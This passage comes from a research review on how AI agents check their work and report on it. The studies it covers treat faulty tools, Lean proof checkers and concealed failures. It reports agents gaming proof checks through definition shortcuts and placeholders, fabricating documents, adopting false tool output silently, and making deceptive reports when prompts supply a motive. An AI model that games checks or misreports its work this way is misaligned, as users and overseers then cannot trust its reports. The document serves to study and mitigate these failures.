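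| Wrong candidates in which a check exposed an error | 61.4% | 48.9–71.5% |
| Correct candidates that passed | 90.3% | 86.8–93.1% |
| Failed checks where the candidate was wrong | 92.7% | 85.5–98.7% |
| Passed checks where the candidate was correct | 51.5% | 29.8–67.3% |
| Exposed errors that the agent repaired | 49.4% | 23.7–75.7% |

Candidates that failed the checks were usually wrong, but only about half of those that passed were correct. The checks were not much worse than the invented test suite above, passing 90% of correct candidates and at most 39% of wrong ones. The main difference is that fewer than a third of the candidates were correct. Putting the averages into the formula gives a 52% chance that a candidate that passes is correct, close to the measured figure. If 60% of the candidates had been correct, that chance would have been 78% with the same checks.

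The same effect explains why a model can catch a larger share of its errors while its passes are less reliable. Checks by Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, exposed errors in 70% of its wrong candidates, compared with 50% for GPT-5.5. Yet only 30% of the small model's candidates that passed were correct, compared with 64% for GPT-5.5, because fewer of the small model's candidates were correct in the first place (12%, compared with 49%).

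The detection rate of 61% probably overstates how many errors the agents noticed. The labelling rules counted an error as exposed if the output visibly contradicted a requirement, even when the agent at first overlooked it, so some of the failed repairs may be errors that the agent never saw. The rules also counted a narrow success, such as confirming that a file existed, as a pass. The labels are imperfect too. On 20 human-reviewed transcripts, the three labelling models got between 77% and 87% entirely right.

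These figures describe first drafts, not final messages. Agents kept working after their checks, and average success rose from 32% for the first draft to 57% at the end. In one run, GLM-5.2 wrote a proof that addition is commutative, and the compiler rejected it, giving the line number and the mismatched terms. The agent corrected that step, recompiled the proof and stopped with a correct solution. Models differed more in their success at repairing errors than at detecting them, and repair success had a correlation of 0.98 with final accuracy.

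To improve both steps, Luo and colleagues trained three small models on demonstrations of checking and repair. The small model worked until it had a candidate solution. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, then took over in the same environment, with instructions to check the candidate, repair any fault and check again. They kept only the runs that ended correctly, removed the instructions and trained the small model to imitate GLM-5.2's part. For comparison, they trained the same small models on full runs by GLM-5.2. The table gives success rates on TerminalBench 2.1.

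| Model | Before training | Trained on full runs | Trained on checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks unlike those in the training data, training small models to imitate a stronger model's full runs lowered their scores by 6 to 26 points. The new method changed their scores by −2.2, +2.2 and +4.3 points. The researchers attribute the drops from imitation to the stronger model making different mistakes, which gives the small models little practice at checking the kinds of mistakes they make themselves.

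Part of the gain came before any check, because the trained models' first candidates were also 5.5 points more accurate on average. More accurate first candidates make a pass more trustworthy even if the checks stay the same. The results measure task success, so they don't show whether the trained models also report their remaining failures more truthfully.

### Tests that share the agent's mistake

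The agents in that study chose or wrote their own checks. If an agent misunderstands a requirement, it can build the same misunderstanding into the code and the test, and the test will pass. The calculation for five attempts assumed that the test's errors are independent of the agent's, which overstates the test's reliability in such cases.

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 73 software features. The agents built each feature in two to ten stages, adding to their own earlier code, and nobody told them whether a stage had worked. Hidden tests checked the new behaviour at each stage.

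The agent's own last test passed in about 74% of stages. Of these stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages and 45.2% of those where the last test failed. A pass therefore multiplied the odds of correctness by only 1.1. When the previous stage had failed, only 24.5% of stages with a passing last test were correct, because the agent was usually building on a fault it had not noticed.

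An agent's last test result can look uninformative even when testing was useful, because the agent may already have fixed the problems its earlier tests caught. But the agents also wrote tests with the wrong expectations. Even where their tests addressed every acceptance criterion, 45% of stages failed the hidden tests. The first author examined 60 stages in which such tests had passed and the hidden ones failed. In all 60, the agent had the information it needed to write a better test. A specification stated the first missed expectation outright in 34 stages, the specifications implied it in 12, and it followed from the agent's starting code in 14.

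Agents also tended to discount failing tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, they attributed the failure to something unrelated or to an existing fault. Some of these explanations were probably right, since 45.2% of the stages that ended this way passed the hidden tests. But in only 23 of the 321 had the agent run the same test on the starting code to confirm its explanation.

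Other weaknesses let tests pass almost automatically. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026), a study of test code in agents' contributions to public repositories, describes tests that run the code without checking its output. Some replace the module they are supposed to test with a stand-in. Others record the program's current behavior as the expected result, so they pass even if that behavior is a bug.

*More with Less* (2026) covers the translation of scientific programs. Of 999 outputs, 117 (11.7%) passed the check that ran during the work but failed a stricter one afterwards. The most common reasons for failing were placeholder code (31 cases), numerical errors (28) and skipped verification (25). The stricter check was a language model's judgement, so the 11.7% figure is an estimate.

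Checks also sometimes reject correct work. *VerifierBench* (2026) had models write programs that judge other agents' results. In one set-up with GPT-6 Astra, the programs for 69 of 222 tasks rejected every correct example. An agent that trusts such a result may change working code or report a fault that does not exist. An agent that learns to expect false alarms may ignore a real fault.

### Tools that return false results

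An agent could protect itself against a faulty checker by comparing the checker's result with what it already knows. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* tested how well 14 models do this. The models answered 418 factual questions with web search, summarised papers and novels through a sub-agent, and solved 300 arithmetic problems with a code executor. The researchers altered the tools' results before the models saw them. These tools mainly supply answers rather than check them, but with either kind of tool the agent has to decide how far to trust the result.

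The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the false content reached the final answer. The override rate is the same share among items the model had answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without a tool. The table gives averages for plausible errors, such as naming Germany's previous chancellor as the current one.

| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
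| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The override rate is the better evidence of misplaced trust, since a model that does not know the answer has good reason to rely on search. Models repeated cruder errors less often, but still too often. They repeated unrelated search answers, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, in 12.6% of cases, and code executor results that were wrong by a factor of 2 to about 100 in 24.5%.

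On a subset of 90 search questions, four frontier models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) also adopted the false answer from search results in 49–59% of cases. The rate was 33–40% on questions they had answered correctly without search. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, because the models had only one attempt without search.

Some models had detected a problem. Qwen3-30B, in its reasoning mode, adopted a plausible but false result from the code executor in 355 runs. Its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 312 of those runs and the correct value in 259, but none of the 355 final answers warned the user. Across all models, 4.2% of the answers that adopted false search or code results included a warning. Excluding Muse Glimmer, which gave most of the warnings, the rate was 1.5%.

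This silence resembles a concealed failure, but the agent may have overcome its doubts about the tool before it answered. The count of conflicts also includes remarks about rounding and formatting. The prompt told the models to use the executor and to end with a number in a fixed format, which may have discouraged disagreement and warnings. When six of the models received the same false arithmetic results as text from the user, they accepted 1.8% of them, compared with 40.2% when the results came from the tool. The two set-ups also differed in whether the model could run code, so the source of the results may not explain the whole gap.

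The researchers tried several remedies. Three additions to the prompt lowered the average adoption rate in the same six models:

| Instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare results with prior knowledge and the task | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Report conflicts and explain the answer | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

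Telling models to compare results with what they knew had the largest effect on search and sub-agents, but it also made them doubt good results, and their accuracy with correct search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling them to verify results barely reduced accuracy, but it also helped only a little, perhaps because further calls went to the same corrupted tool, which would multiply a repeated calculation by the same wrong factor. A second, independent tool might have helped more.

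Labelling search results as having low reliability reduced adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%. Further training helped only slightly at best, and some training methods increased adoption. A simple classifier could almost perfectly distinguish correct from corrupted code results using three models' internal activations. Shifting those activations reduced adoption but did not reliably improve accuracy. It seems that the activations contained information about the error but that this information did not determine the models' answers.

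All of these errors were deliberate, so the rates show how agents respond to a false result, not how often ordinary tools return one.

### Tools that work but describe their results badly

A tool can also work correctly but mislead the agent through the wording of its output. *Who Verifies the Tools?* examines a research assistant that searches an archive of 17,807 historical documents. The output of a search for documents from 1920 began "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 matched and the tool had stopped at 20. Another tool reported that it had searched the full text after reading only the first million characters.

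The experiment paired each incomplete wording with a fuller description of the same result. For the 1920 search, the fuller description was that the output showed the first 20 of 4,772 documents and was not exhaustive. Three models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro) answered a user's question from one version or the other. The study counts any claim that the database contradicts or the evidence cannot support as an "overclaim", a broader definition than the one used here. The table shows how many of 120 answers contained an overclaim.

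| What the wording left out | Incomplete wording | Fuller wording |
|---|---|---|
| How much the tool had searched | 120 | 9 |
| How many results there were | 74 | 0 |
| That a page number was an estimate | 120 | 24 |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 120 | 113 |

The exception in the last row concerns provenance. The archive numbers its documents and its page scans separately, and nearly every document number is also a valid scan number for some unrelated item. The user asked for a scan number, but the output contained only a document number. The right answer was that no scan number was available, but only 7 of the 120 answers based on the fuller wording gave it. Most of the others presented the document number as the scan number.

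The fuller wording was much weaker in these cases, however. In the published example, it only added the tag "doc:" before the number. For the search limit, it told the agent not to claim that the term was absent, while the incomplete version had allowed the agent to tell the user that it was. The large improvements may therefore come partly from instructions, not disclosure alone. For identifiers, the study recommends software that rejects a number of the wrong type.

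Unlike in normal use, the agents could not make a second call to investigate, and the cases came from defects that the researchers already knew about. The study also found similar defects outside the archive, in two open-source agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, using a short prompt that asked coding agents to compare each tool's output with its code.

A second model that reads the same output can make the same mistake. The study gave three verifier models a fixed false answer, such as the claim that the archive held exactly 20 documents from 1920, and asked whether the tool output supported it. For the first three kinds of defect, the verifiers accepted the false answers in all 90 judgements when they saw the incomplete wording and rejected them in all 90 when they saw the fuller wording. For the identifiers, the fuller wording reduced acceptance only from 18 of 30 judgements to 14.

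Under the incomplete wording, the verifiers were arguably right to call the answers supported, since nothing they were shown contradicted the claims. A further test therefore varied both the question and the evidence. Two verifiers judged each of 46 false answers that agents had actually written, and the table shows how many of the 92 judgements accepted the answer.

| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | With the missing facts |
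|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 88 | 56 |
| Is the answer correct? | 90 | 0 |

Asking the verifiers a stricter question did not help when they had only the tool's own account of what it had done. They rejected every false answer only when they also had facts from outside that account and were asked whether the answer was correct.

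## Proof checkers and what they certify

A proof checker is the most exact checker an agent can have, because it rejects any step of a mathematical argument that does not follow. An agent that uses one can still give a false report if the theorem it proved is not the one its user had in mind.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs as code. A very short example is

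`theorem double_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n + n) := sorry`

The part before `:=` states that *n* + *n* is even for every natural number *n*, and the proof belongs after it. Lean breaks a proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows the rules of logic. This example has no proof yet, only the placeholder `sorry`, which makes Lean assume the result so that people can compile a project before finishing it. Lean normally prints a warning about the placeholder, but the project still builds.

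Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, point out that if the kernel accepts a proof that uses no unproved assumptions, only an error in the checker could make the proof wrong. Nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. But a project that compiles can fall short of a proved theorem in several ways:

- The proof may contain a placeholder, or rely on another result that does.
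- It may rely on an extra axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's logic has three standard axioms, but an author can declare more, including the theorem itself.
- A definition may differ from the usual one in a way that makes the theorem easy.
- The theorem may leave out a condition or part of the question, or set conditions that nothing can meet.

Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, including `sorry`, so a single command exposes placeholders and extra axioms. The list does not reveal a misleading definition or statement, because that changes what the theorem says rather than how the agent proved it. Someone has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the intended claim.

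### Compiled proofs that failed an audit

The survey by Gusev and Bernal Neira cites two counts of accepted work that contained no real proof. One comes from *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026). According to the survey, agents in that study got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition. If an agent had written "Lean accepted my solution" about one of those tasks, the statement would have been true, but a user would have been wrong to conclude that the theorem was proved, and the list of axioms would not have revealed the mistake.

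The other count comes from an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, tested three small models trained to write Lean proofs. Each model made many complete attempts at each problem, and software compiled every attempt and scanned it for `sorry`. The researchers then used Lean to list the axioms behind each proof that passed. For one model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, many of the accepted solutions to PutnamBench, a set of 659 competition problems, still depended on a placeholder.

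| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Quadrupling the number of independent attempts seemed to solve five more problems, but the audited count rose by only one. With tree search, which uses earlier results to choose what to try next, the apparent gain was 17 problems and the audited gain was nine. More attempts gave a faulty check more chances to accept an invalid proof. Vamshi and Yang ran each of these settings once and do not attribute the invalid proofs to the search method. The other two models produced no invalid proofs, and DeepSeek's model produced them only on PutnamBench.

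*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes the underlying bug. In Lean versions before 4.20, one automated command could leave a gap in a proof without triggering the usual warning. Vamshi and Yang used version 4.15. The surrounding software accepted proofs when no warning appeared, although Lean's list of axioms showed the gap. Vamshi and Yang call the behaviour "reward hacking", but the model only writes proofs and makes no statement about them, so these counts don't measure its candour.

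### Correct proofs of the wrong theorem

Ammanamanchi and colleagues mainly looked for defects that no list of axioms would have caught. Their programs searched 13 versions of five sets of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in all, including many duplicates. They found 398 defects that a machine could confirm, such as theorems with a counterexample or with conditions that nothing can meet. Another 4,435 findings were warnings, some of them false alarms.

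One theorem about linear maps omitted the condition that the space is finite-dimensional. Another problem required proving an inequality and finding the cases of equality, but its Lean version required only the inequality. Lean's arithmetic can also change a statement's meaning unnoticed. For natural numbers, Lean sets 2 − 3 to 0, so the identity (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* is false if copied from a textbook without requiring *a* ≥ *b*. Such defects can lower or raise a model's score, since a false statement has no proof and a vacuous one is trivial to prove.

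The same problem occurs in research-level work. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a formalization in kinetic theory in which Lean accepted a statement about a class of functions, and a human reviewer noticed that the class contained only the zero function. They also discuss the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that OpenAI announced in September 2026. Lean had checked the proof, but mathematicians still had to establish whether the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim.

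Careful readers miss such mismatches too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), a team wrote and reviewed formal versions of 50 published theorems, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit them. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal versions, which the team confirmed and fixed. For seven other theorems, the published papers themselves had left out assumptions. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reports at least three formal statements that most human reviewers had accepted but Lean later showed to be unfaithful.

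An agent can repeatedly miss errors when it reviews its own statements. For *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) spent about 500 hours supervising Claude Opus 4.5 as it built a 30,000-line Lean library for statistical learning theory. Three false statements survived several rounds of the AI's own review. One used a rectangle as an upper bound on the area under a curve that was not monotone. Another claimed that at least one of two conditions always holds, but neither holds for some parameter values.

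Zhang and colleagues introduce these cases as successful proofs of false statements, but in their detailed account, the agent kept reporting `sorry` and proposing ever larger rewrites each time until a person constructed a counterexample. The checker worked correctly, and the agent honestly reported that the proof was missing, but it had not worked out that no proof could exist.

A persistent `sorry` is ambiguous evidence, however. Elsewhere in the project, the agent got stuck in the same way on a true theorem, and it finished the proof once the researchers supplied a missing trick. Zhang and colleagues recommend rechecking the statement whenever `sorry` persists, and having a person review every target statement before the agent starts the proof.

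### Fixing the statement before the work begins

If an agent can choose both the theorem and the proof, a user has to inspect both. *FrontierMath Erdős* avoids this by fixing the theorem in advance. For this benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave agents 68 open conjectures, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and asked for a Lean proof of each conjecture or its negation.

The agent works in one isolated container, where it can run Lean as often as it likes. A second container holds a clean copy of Lean and a program called Comparator, which judges submissions. Only the source text of the proof passes from one to the other, so an agent gains nothing by altering its own copy of Lean or of the problem. Comparator accepts a submission only if it meets these conditions:

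1. The theorem is identical to the trusted statement.
2. Every definition that the statement depends on is identical to the trusted version.
3. The proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, which rules out `sorry`.
4. The whole proof passes through the kernel again from the beginning.

An attempt ends when the agent has resolved the conjecture or runs out of money or time. A message announcing success does not count as a resolution. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures within the limit of $300 each and reached that limit on the other 66 without an accepted proof. Four other models resolved none. With so few real successes, a checker that passed even 5% of wrong proofs could have accepted more wrong proofs than correct ones.

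Adamczewski and Bloom still have to trust the kernel, Comparator, the software that isolates them, and the statements being proved. Fifty of the statements came from Formal Conjectures, a public library of formalized open problems, and Bloom compared each of the other 18 with the original problem. According to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Formal Conjectures held 3,604 statements in October 2026 and had merged 511 fixes for incorrectly formalized statements. A faulty statement is therefore probably the most likely reason an accepted proof would fail to prove the intended result.

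The benchmark counts accepted proofs, so it does not show how often agents wrongly claimed to have one. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (Pegden, 2026) describes such claims. In Pegden's early experiments on translating research papers into Lean, a simple script could keep prompting an agent until the agent said it had finished. Agents sometimes claimed a complete proof while `sorry` still stood in for parts of it. These are false successes, and they may also be concealed failures if the agents had seen Lean's warning, but Pegden does not report how often this happened or give evidence of what the agents had seen.

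Fixing that problem exposed others. Even strong agents often buried one unfaithful definition deep in the project, which undermined every theorem that relied on it. Agents also reported progress without making any. Lean will accept a proof of "if *H*, then the theorem" even when *H* is as hard to prove as the theorem itself. In one experiment, an agent renamed and repackaged an unproved assumption for about 150 rounds, in a file that grew to thousands of lines. Each update, such as "I've reduced the problem to this", could be literally true and still mislead the reader.

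Pegden's system, Trellis, has a separate control for each of these failures. Ordinary software, not a model, runs every build that counts, in an environment the agent cannot reach. Before the proof work starts, that software identifies which definitions and statements affect the meaning of the target theorems, and a person approves them. For one theorem from a 2026 paper by Domagoj Bradač, the person had to read only the theorem and two definitions. An agent can change an approved item later only if a person approves the change. An agent that cannot finish a proof has to split it into smaller steps, and other agents check that the new steps add real detail and match the mathematics.

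Trellis formalized five theorems from Bradač's paper in about two days. The result ran to 12,854 lines, with 119 theorems and lemmas, none of which depended on `sorry` or a nonstandard axiom. Pegden did not repeat the run with the controls switched off, so it shows that the design can work but not how many false claims the design prevented.

### Reports that go further than the proof

With these safeguards, a proof checker reliably establishes only that a formal statement follows from given axioms, and an agent can still claim more in its message. One of Astra's results concerns graphs in which every part with *n* vertices becomes bipartite (colourable with two colours) after the removal of at most *f*(*n*) edges. The Lean proof establishes that, for some slowly growing *f*, every such graph can be coloured with at most three colours. The argument behind it appears to work for *f*(*n*) of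 about log *n* / log log *n*, but Lean checked only that some such function exists. Adamczewski and Bloom mark this difference by writing that the stronger version "appears" to follow. An agent that said Lean had verified the stronger version would be making an unsupported claim, even if that version is true.

Some projects restrict the words an agent or program may use for a result. In *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026), a result counts only when the whole project builds, and "unconditional" applies only to theorems with no unproved hypotheses. Reviews by other AI models led the team to narrow statements that claimed too much. *KAPPA* (2026), a system that checks proofs in statistics papers, separates "verified unconditionally" from results that depend on a cited theorem or a fact missing from Lean's library. It also has separate verdicts for running out of budget and failing to translate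 a statement, so neither counts as an error in the paper. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), agents report PROVED, FALSE or, for unfinished proofs, PARTIAL.

Labels like these make it easier to state exactly what Lean has checked, but they do not show whether the statement is the right one. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes Palomar, a registry of Lean proofs that opened in August 2026. Palomar also uses AI to review whether each formal statement fairly represents the informal one, though its policy warns that this is not an expert review.

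### Admitting failure with and without Lean

None of these studies compares how often the same model admits failure with and without Lean. The individual cases differ: the agent in the statistics library kept admitting that its proof was missing, while agents in Pegden's early experiments claimed to have finished. A direct test would give one model the same hard theorems under both conditions and count how often it falsely claimed a proof.

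The nearest comparison is in Pan, Tan and colleagues' *Algebraic World Model* (2026). Their system explores an unfamiliar video game, writes down the rules it infers and uses Lean to prove what those rules allow. They made two levels unwinnable by setting the action limit just below the minimum needed to win, and ran the system three times on each. In all six runs, it produced a Lean proof that its inferred rules allowed no win. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, with coding tools, produced no such proof in twelve runs. Some of those runs gave a wrong minimum and others reached no conclusion, which may have been the honest answer. On one level, Astra correctly reported that winning was impossible, but it gave an unproved minimum of 22 when the true minimum was 19.

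The two sides differed in much more than access to Lean, so the experiment cannot isolate the checker's effect. Pan and colleagues scored proofs and costs but did not score whether either side admitted failure. Their system also made mistakes that Lean could not catch. In two of its six runs, the proof was valid but the minimum cost was wrong because the inferred rules did not match the game. The system corrected both errors only after the researchers told it a lower-cost win existed.

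## Reports that hide a failure the agent has met

An agent that has seen Lean's warning about a `sorry` and still reports a finished proof would learn nothing by running Lean again. Running a check can help an agent correct an honest error, but when the agent hides a failure it has already seen, the check can help only by leaving a record that other people or programs can read.

In the first section's model, the gain from a checker was *cd*(*h* − *a*), which depends on the agent being more candid after a failing result than without one. If the agent already knows that its work failed, another failing result makes no difference, so *h* = *a* and the gain is zero. For such failures, let *v* be the chance that the reader sees a record of the failure. The reader is misled only if the agent hides the failure and no record gets through:

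P(reader misled) = (1 − *h*)(1 − *v*)

If an agent admits 20% of its known failures and the record reaches the reader 70% of the time, the share of failures that mislead the reader falls from 80% to 24%, even though the agent is no more candid than before. This assumes that the two events are independent and that the reader trusts the record over the agent's message. Knowing that someone will read the record might also make the agent admit more of its failures.

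### Broken tools and missing documents

Guo and colleagues built 200 tasks, 40 of each of five types, in which something prevents the agent from doing what the user asked. The requests are ordinary, and they removed any wording that pressed the agent for an answer or warned it against fabrication. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

| What goes wrong | What a concealing agent does | Average rate | Range across models |
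|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | Answers without mentioning the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacks the needed information | Answers as if the file supported it | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is beside it | Uses the other file without mentioning it | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| There is no download tool | Leaves out the failed download | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
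| The document to download does not exist | Leaves out the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

In the two kinds of download task, agents also wrote a substitute document and passed it off as the real one in 22.3% and 45.0% of runs. The study counted a substitute as honest if the agent's message or the document hinted that it was synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote substitutes but labelled them, so its rates were 5% and 0%.

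Some transcripts suggest that the agent had noticed the failure. In one, the agent's code searched a file for a drug's dose and printed "Dose found: None". The agent then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. But this evidence comes from ten transcripts that the researchers selected. For the main rates, a judge model compared the agent's final response with the task and the document. This comparison cannot distinguish agents that hid a failure from those that overlooked it.

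The researchers then changed the instructions for three of the models. The table shows how the share of runs that hid the failure changed.

| Change to the instructions | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No required answer format | 87.5% → 47.5% | 95% → 72.5% | 87.5% → 52.5% |
| No second task after the download | 90% → 70% | 90% → 76.3% | 62.5% → 60% |
| No hints about the document's content | 90% → 90% | 90% → 88.8% | 62.5% → 70% |
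| Explicit order not to guess and to report problems | 63.8% → 25% | 83.3% → 50% | 77.5% → 30% |

The answer format had a large effect, possibly because agents that must choose one of four options have no obvious place to say that the file would not open. Removing the second task made agents admit more failed downloads, but they fabricated documents as often as before or slightly more often.

In a further test, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Guo and colleagues gave an agent a dedicated tool for reporting failure. When the agent's reading tool was broken, concealment fell from 92.5% to 25%. The agent mostly admitted the failure once it had a standard way to do so, which is hard to reconcile with a determined effort to deceive. When the download tool was missing, however, concealment fell only from 97.5% to 87.5%. Fabrication of documents fell from 62.5% to 27.5%.

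### Failures in plain view

An agent may not treat an error in its prompt as a failure. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) injected faults into the tools of six models. Agents treated a fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the normal format. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials that had none, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms that happened to be right. Prompting agents to check after each call did not eliminate the gap between the two detection rates.

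*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave models a user's request and an explicit record of a failed tool, such as a crashed test runner, and had them write only the reply. Human readers scored 3,600 replies from six models. When the models had no special instructions, 22.8% of replies claimed a success that the failure had ruled out.

Nearly all of these false claims came from two kinds of prompt. In the first three models tested, the rate was 85.0% when the user demanded a definite choice. It was also high when the user pressed the model to conceal the failure, though the published figures imply at most about 58%. It was close to zero when the prompt was neutral and when the user was in a hurry or expected a particular answer. Each kind of prompt came with different tasks, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

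Those near-zero rates are far below the rates Guo and colleagues found. The models were mostly newer, and the tasks had one step and no follow-up work. But many of Guo and colleagues' prompts also demanded an answer in a fixed format, and both studies found more concealment when the prompt left little room to admit failure.

Zhu and colleagues lowered the rate from 22.8% to 9.3% by instructing agents to be transparent, and to 0.8% by requiring a report with separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action. With the required report, no model exceeded 2%, and the share of useful replies rose from 74.9% to 98.8%. The form came with its own wording and rules, so the experiment does not show which part lowered the rate. The experiment also included no successful tool calls, so it could not test whether the form makes agents doubt work they have completed.

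Sethi and colleagues found that adding one sentence naming a failure state cut dishonest responses by an order of magnitude. These remedies made it easier for the agent to recognise a failure as something to report, or gave it somewhere to report it, but none gave it new evidence about its work.

### Giving the agent a reason to hide the failure

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, tested how reports change when the prompt supplies a motive. They wrote 1,532 pairs of tasks with the same facts, files, tools and budgets. One version of each pair asks for routine work. The other adds a short text that introduces one of four conditions:

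- pressure, such as a penalty for missing a deadline
- an incentive, such as extra resources for finishing
- an opportunity, such as a recipient who cannot check the work
- a conflict between accuracy and another goal

In the coding tasks, the agent inspects a faulty function, works on it and writes a report for a named recipient. The extra text can appear before the agent starts work, after it has seen the test results, and when it writes the report. A single task can include the extra text at all three points, so the results do not show at which of these points a motive matters most.

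A judge model, Claude Fable 5, read the full record of each run and called it deceptive only if five conditions held. Outside evidence had to establish the truth, and the agent had to have received that information before its final report. The report had to contradict the information on a relevant point, in a way that could mislead the recipient. The judge also had to rule out ordinary errors and failures that the agent had disclosed. An agent that left the task unfinished could still be honest if it marked the task as pending or passed it to a person. If the agent saw only passing tests but its code failed hidden ones, the judge counted this as an ordinary error. The judge agreed with the combined verdict of human readers in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

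The table averages the published rates for nine models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Type of task | Neutral version | Version with a motive |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the result | 9.8% | 51.3% |
| Coding | 9.7% | 37.3% |
| Long tasks with changing facts | 31.3% | 87.0% |

Some of the added texts are almost instructions to make a false report. In one task, an agent needs a document to confirm that an aircraft's maintenance is complete, and the download fails. The added text reads "Users can't review the files; just return the download location." Another added text is an instruction to mark a security ticket as completed. The higher rates therefore combine two different behaviors, obeying an instruction to mislead someone else and hiding one's own failure from the person who gave the task.

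In one of the long tasks, a safety finding arrives midway and cancels an authorisation that the agent recorded earlier, and the final document must reflect this. The judge's instructions excuse an ordinary mistake only if the agent had not received the contrary facts. The judge could therefore count an agent as deceptive if it read the update but lost track of it. Such cases may explain part of the 31.3% in the neutral versions.

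In the tool-use tasks, incentives produced the highest rates for eight of the nine models, and pressure produced the lowest for seven. However, the researchers wrote different tasks for each condition, so this ranking could partly reflect differences between the tasks. Claude Opus 5's rate fell from 58.7% with an incentive alone to 19.3% with all four conditions combined, while its refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. The researchers suggest that the combined prompts made the manipulation more obvious.

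Xu and colleagues also suggest that rates were lower in coding because tests can expose a false report. If so, the lower rates would be an effect of the record. But Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 had higher rates in coding, with Sonnet 5 at 68.1% in coding and 36.2% in tool use. Coding tasks also differ from the others in many ways besides their tests.

The opportunity texts come closer to testing the effect of a record, because they draw attention to the recipient's inability to check. They raised the rate in every model. But the recipient had the same access in both versions of a task, so the experiment varied only what the prompt emphasised. A direct test would give the recipient the checker's output in one version only and tell the agent so.

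### What counts as deception

Guo and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both infer deception from a mismatch between the report and the record. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception more strictly, as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false, so a researcher has to show both the behaviour and the intention. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) makes no assumption about beliefs and looks only for observable behaviour that could mislead.

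Philosophers have had a similar dispute about deception by people. According to *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), the traditional definition of deceiving someone is causing them to believe something false. Critics object that this includes misleading someone by accident. Others argue that a deceiver need not believe the claim is false, and that leaving someone in a false belief by omission can be enough.

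*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) has models rate how likely their answers are to be correct, but cautions that these ratings do not directly establish what the models internally believe.

Some measures avoid the question. OverclaimBench's definition of an overclaim needs no intent, and Zhu and colleagues score only whether the evidence shown to the model supports its claim. Applied to four cases, the standards give different results:

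| Case | Report claims more success than the record (Guo) | Agent had received the truth (Xu) | Deliberate attempt (*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*) | Claim lacks evidence (Zhu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool wrongly returns "success" and the agent repeats it | Yes | No | No | No |
| An error is in the prompt, but the agent overlooks it and reports success | Yes | Probably | No | Yes |
| The agent's code prints "Dose found: None" and the agent states a dose | Yes | Yes | Only with proof of intent | Yes |
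| The agent invents a document and says so | No | No | No | No |

A user deciding whether to merge code doesn't need to know whether the agent meant to mislead, because the claim is equally unreliable either way. Intent matters more for choosing a remedy. An agent that overlooked an error needs a clearer error message, and one that had nowhere to mention a failure needs a form with a place for it. But an agent that hides failures to gain something could fill in any form falsely.

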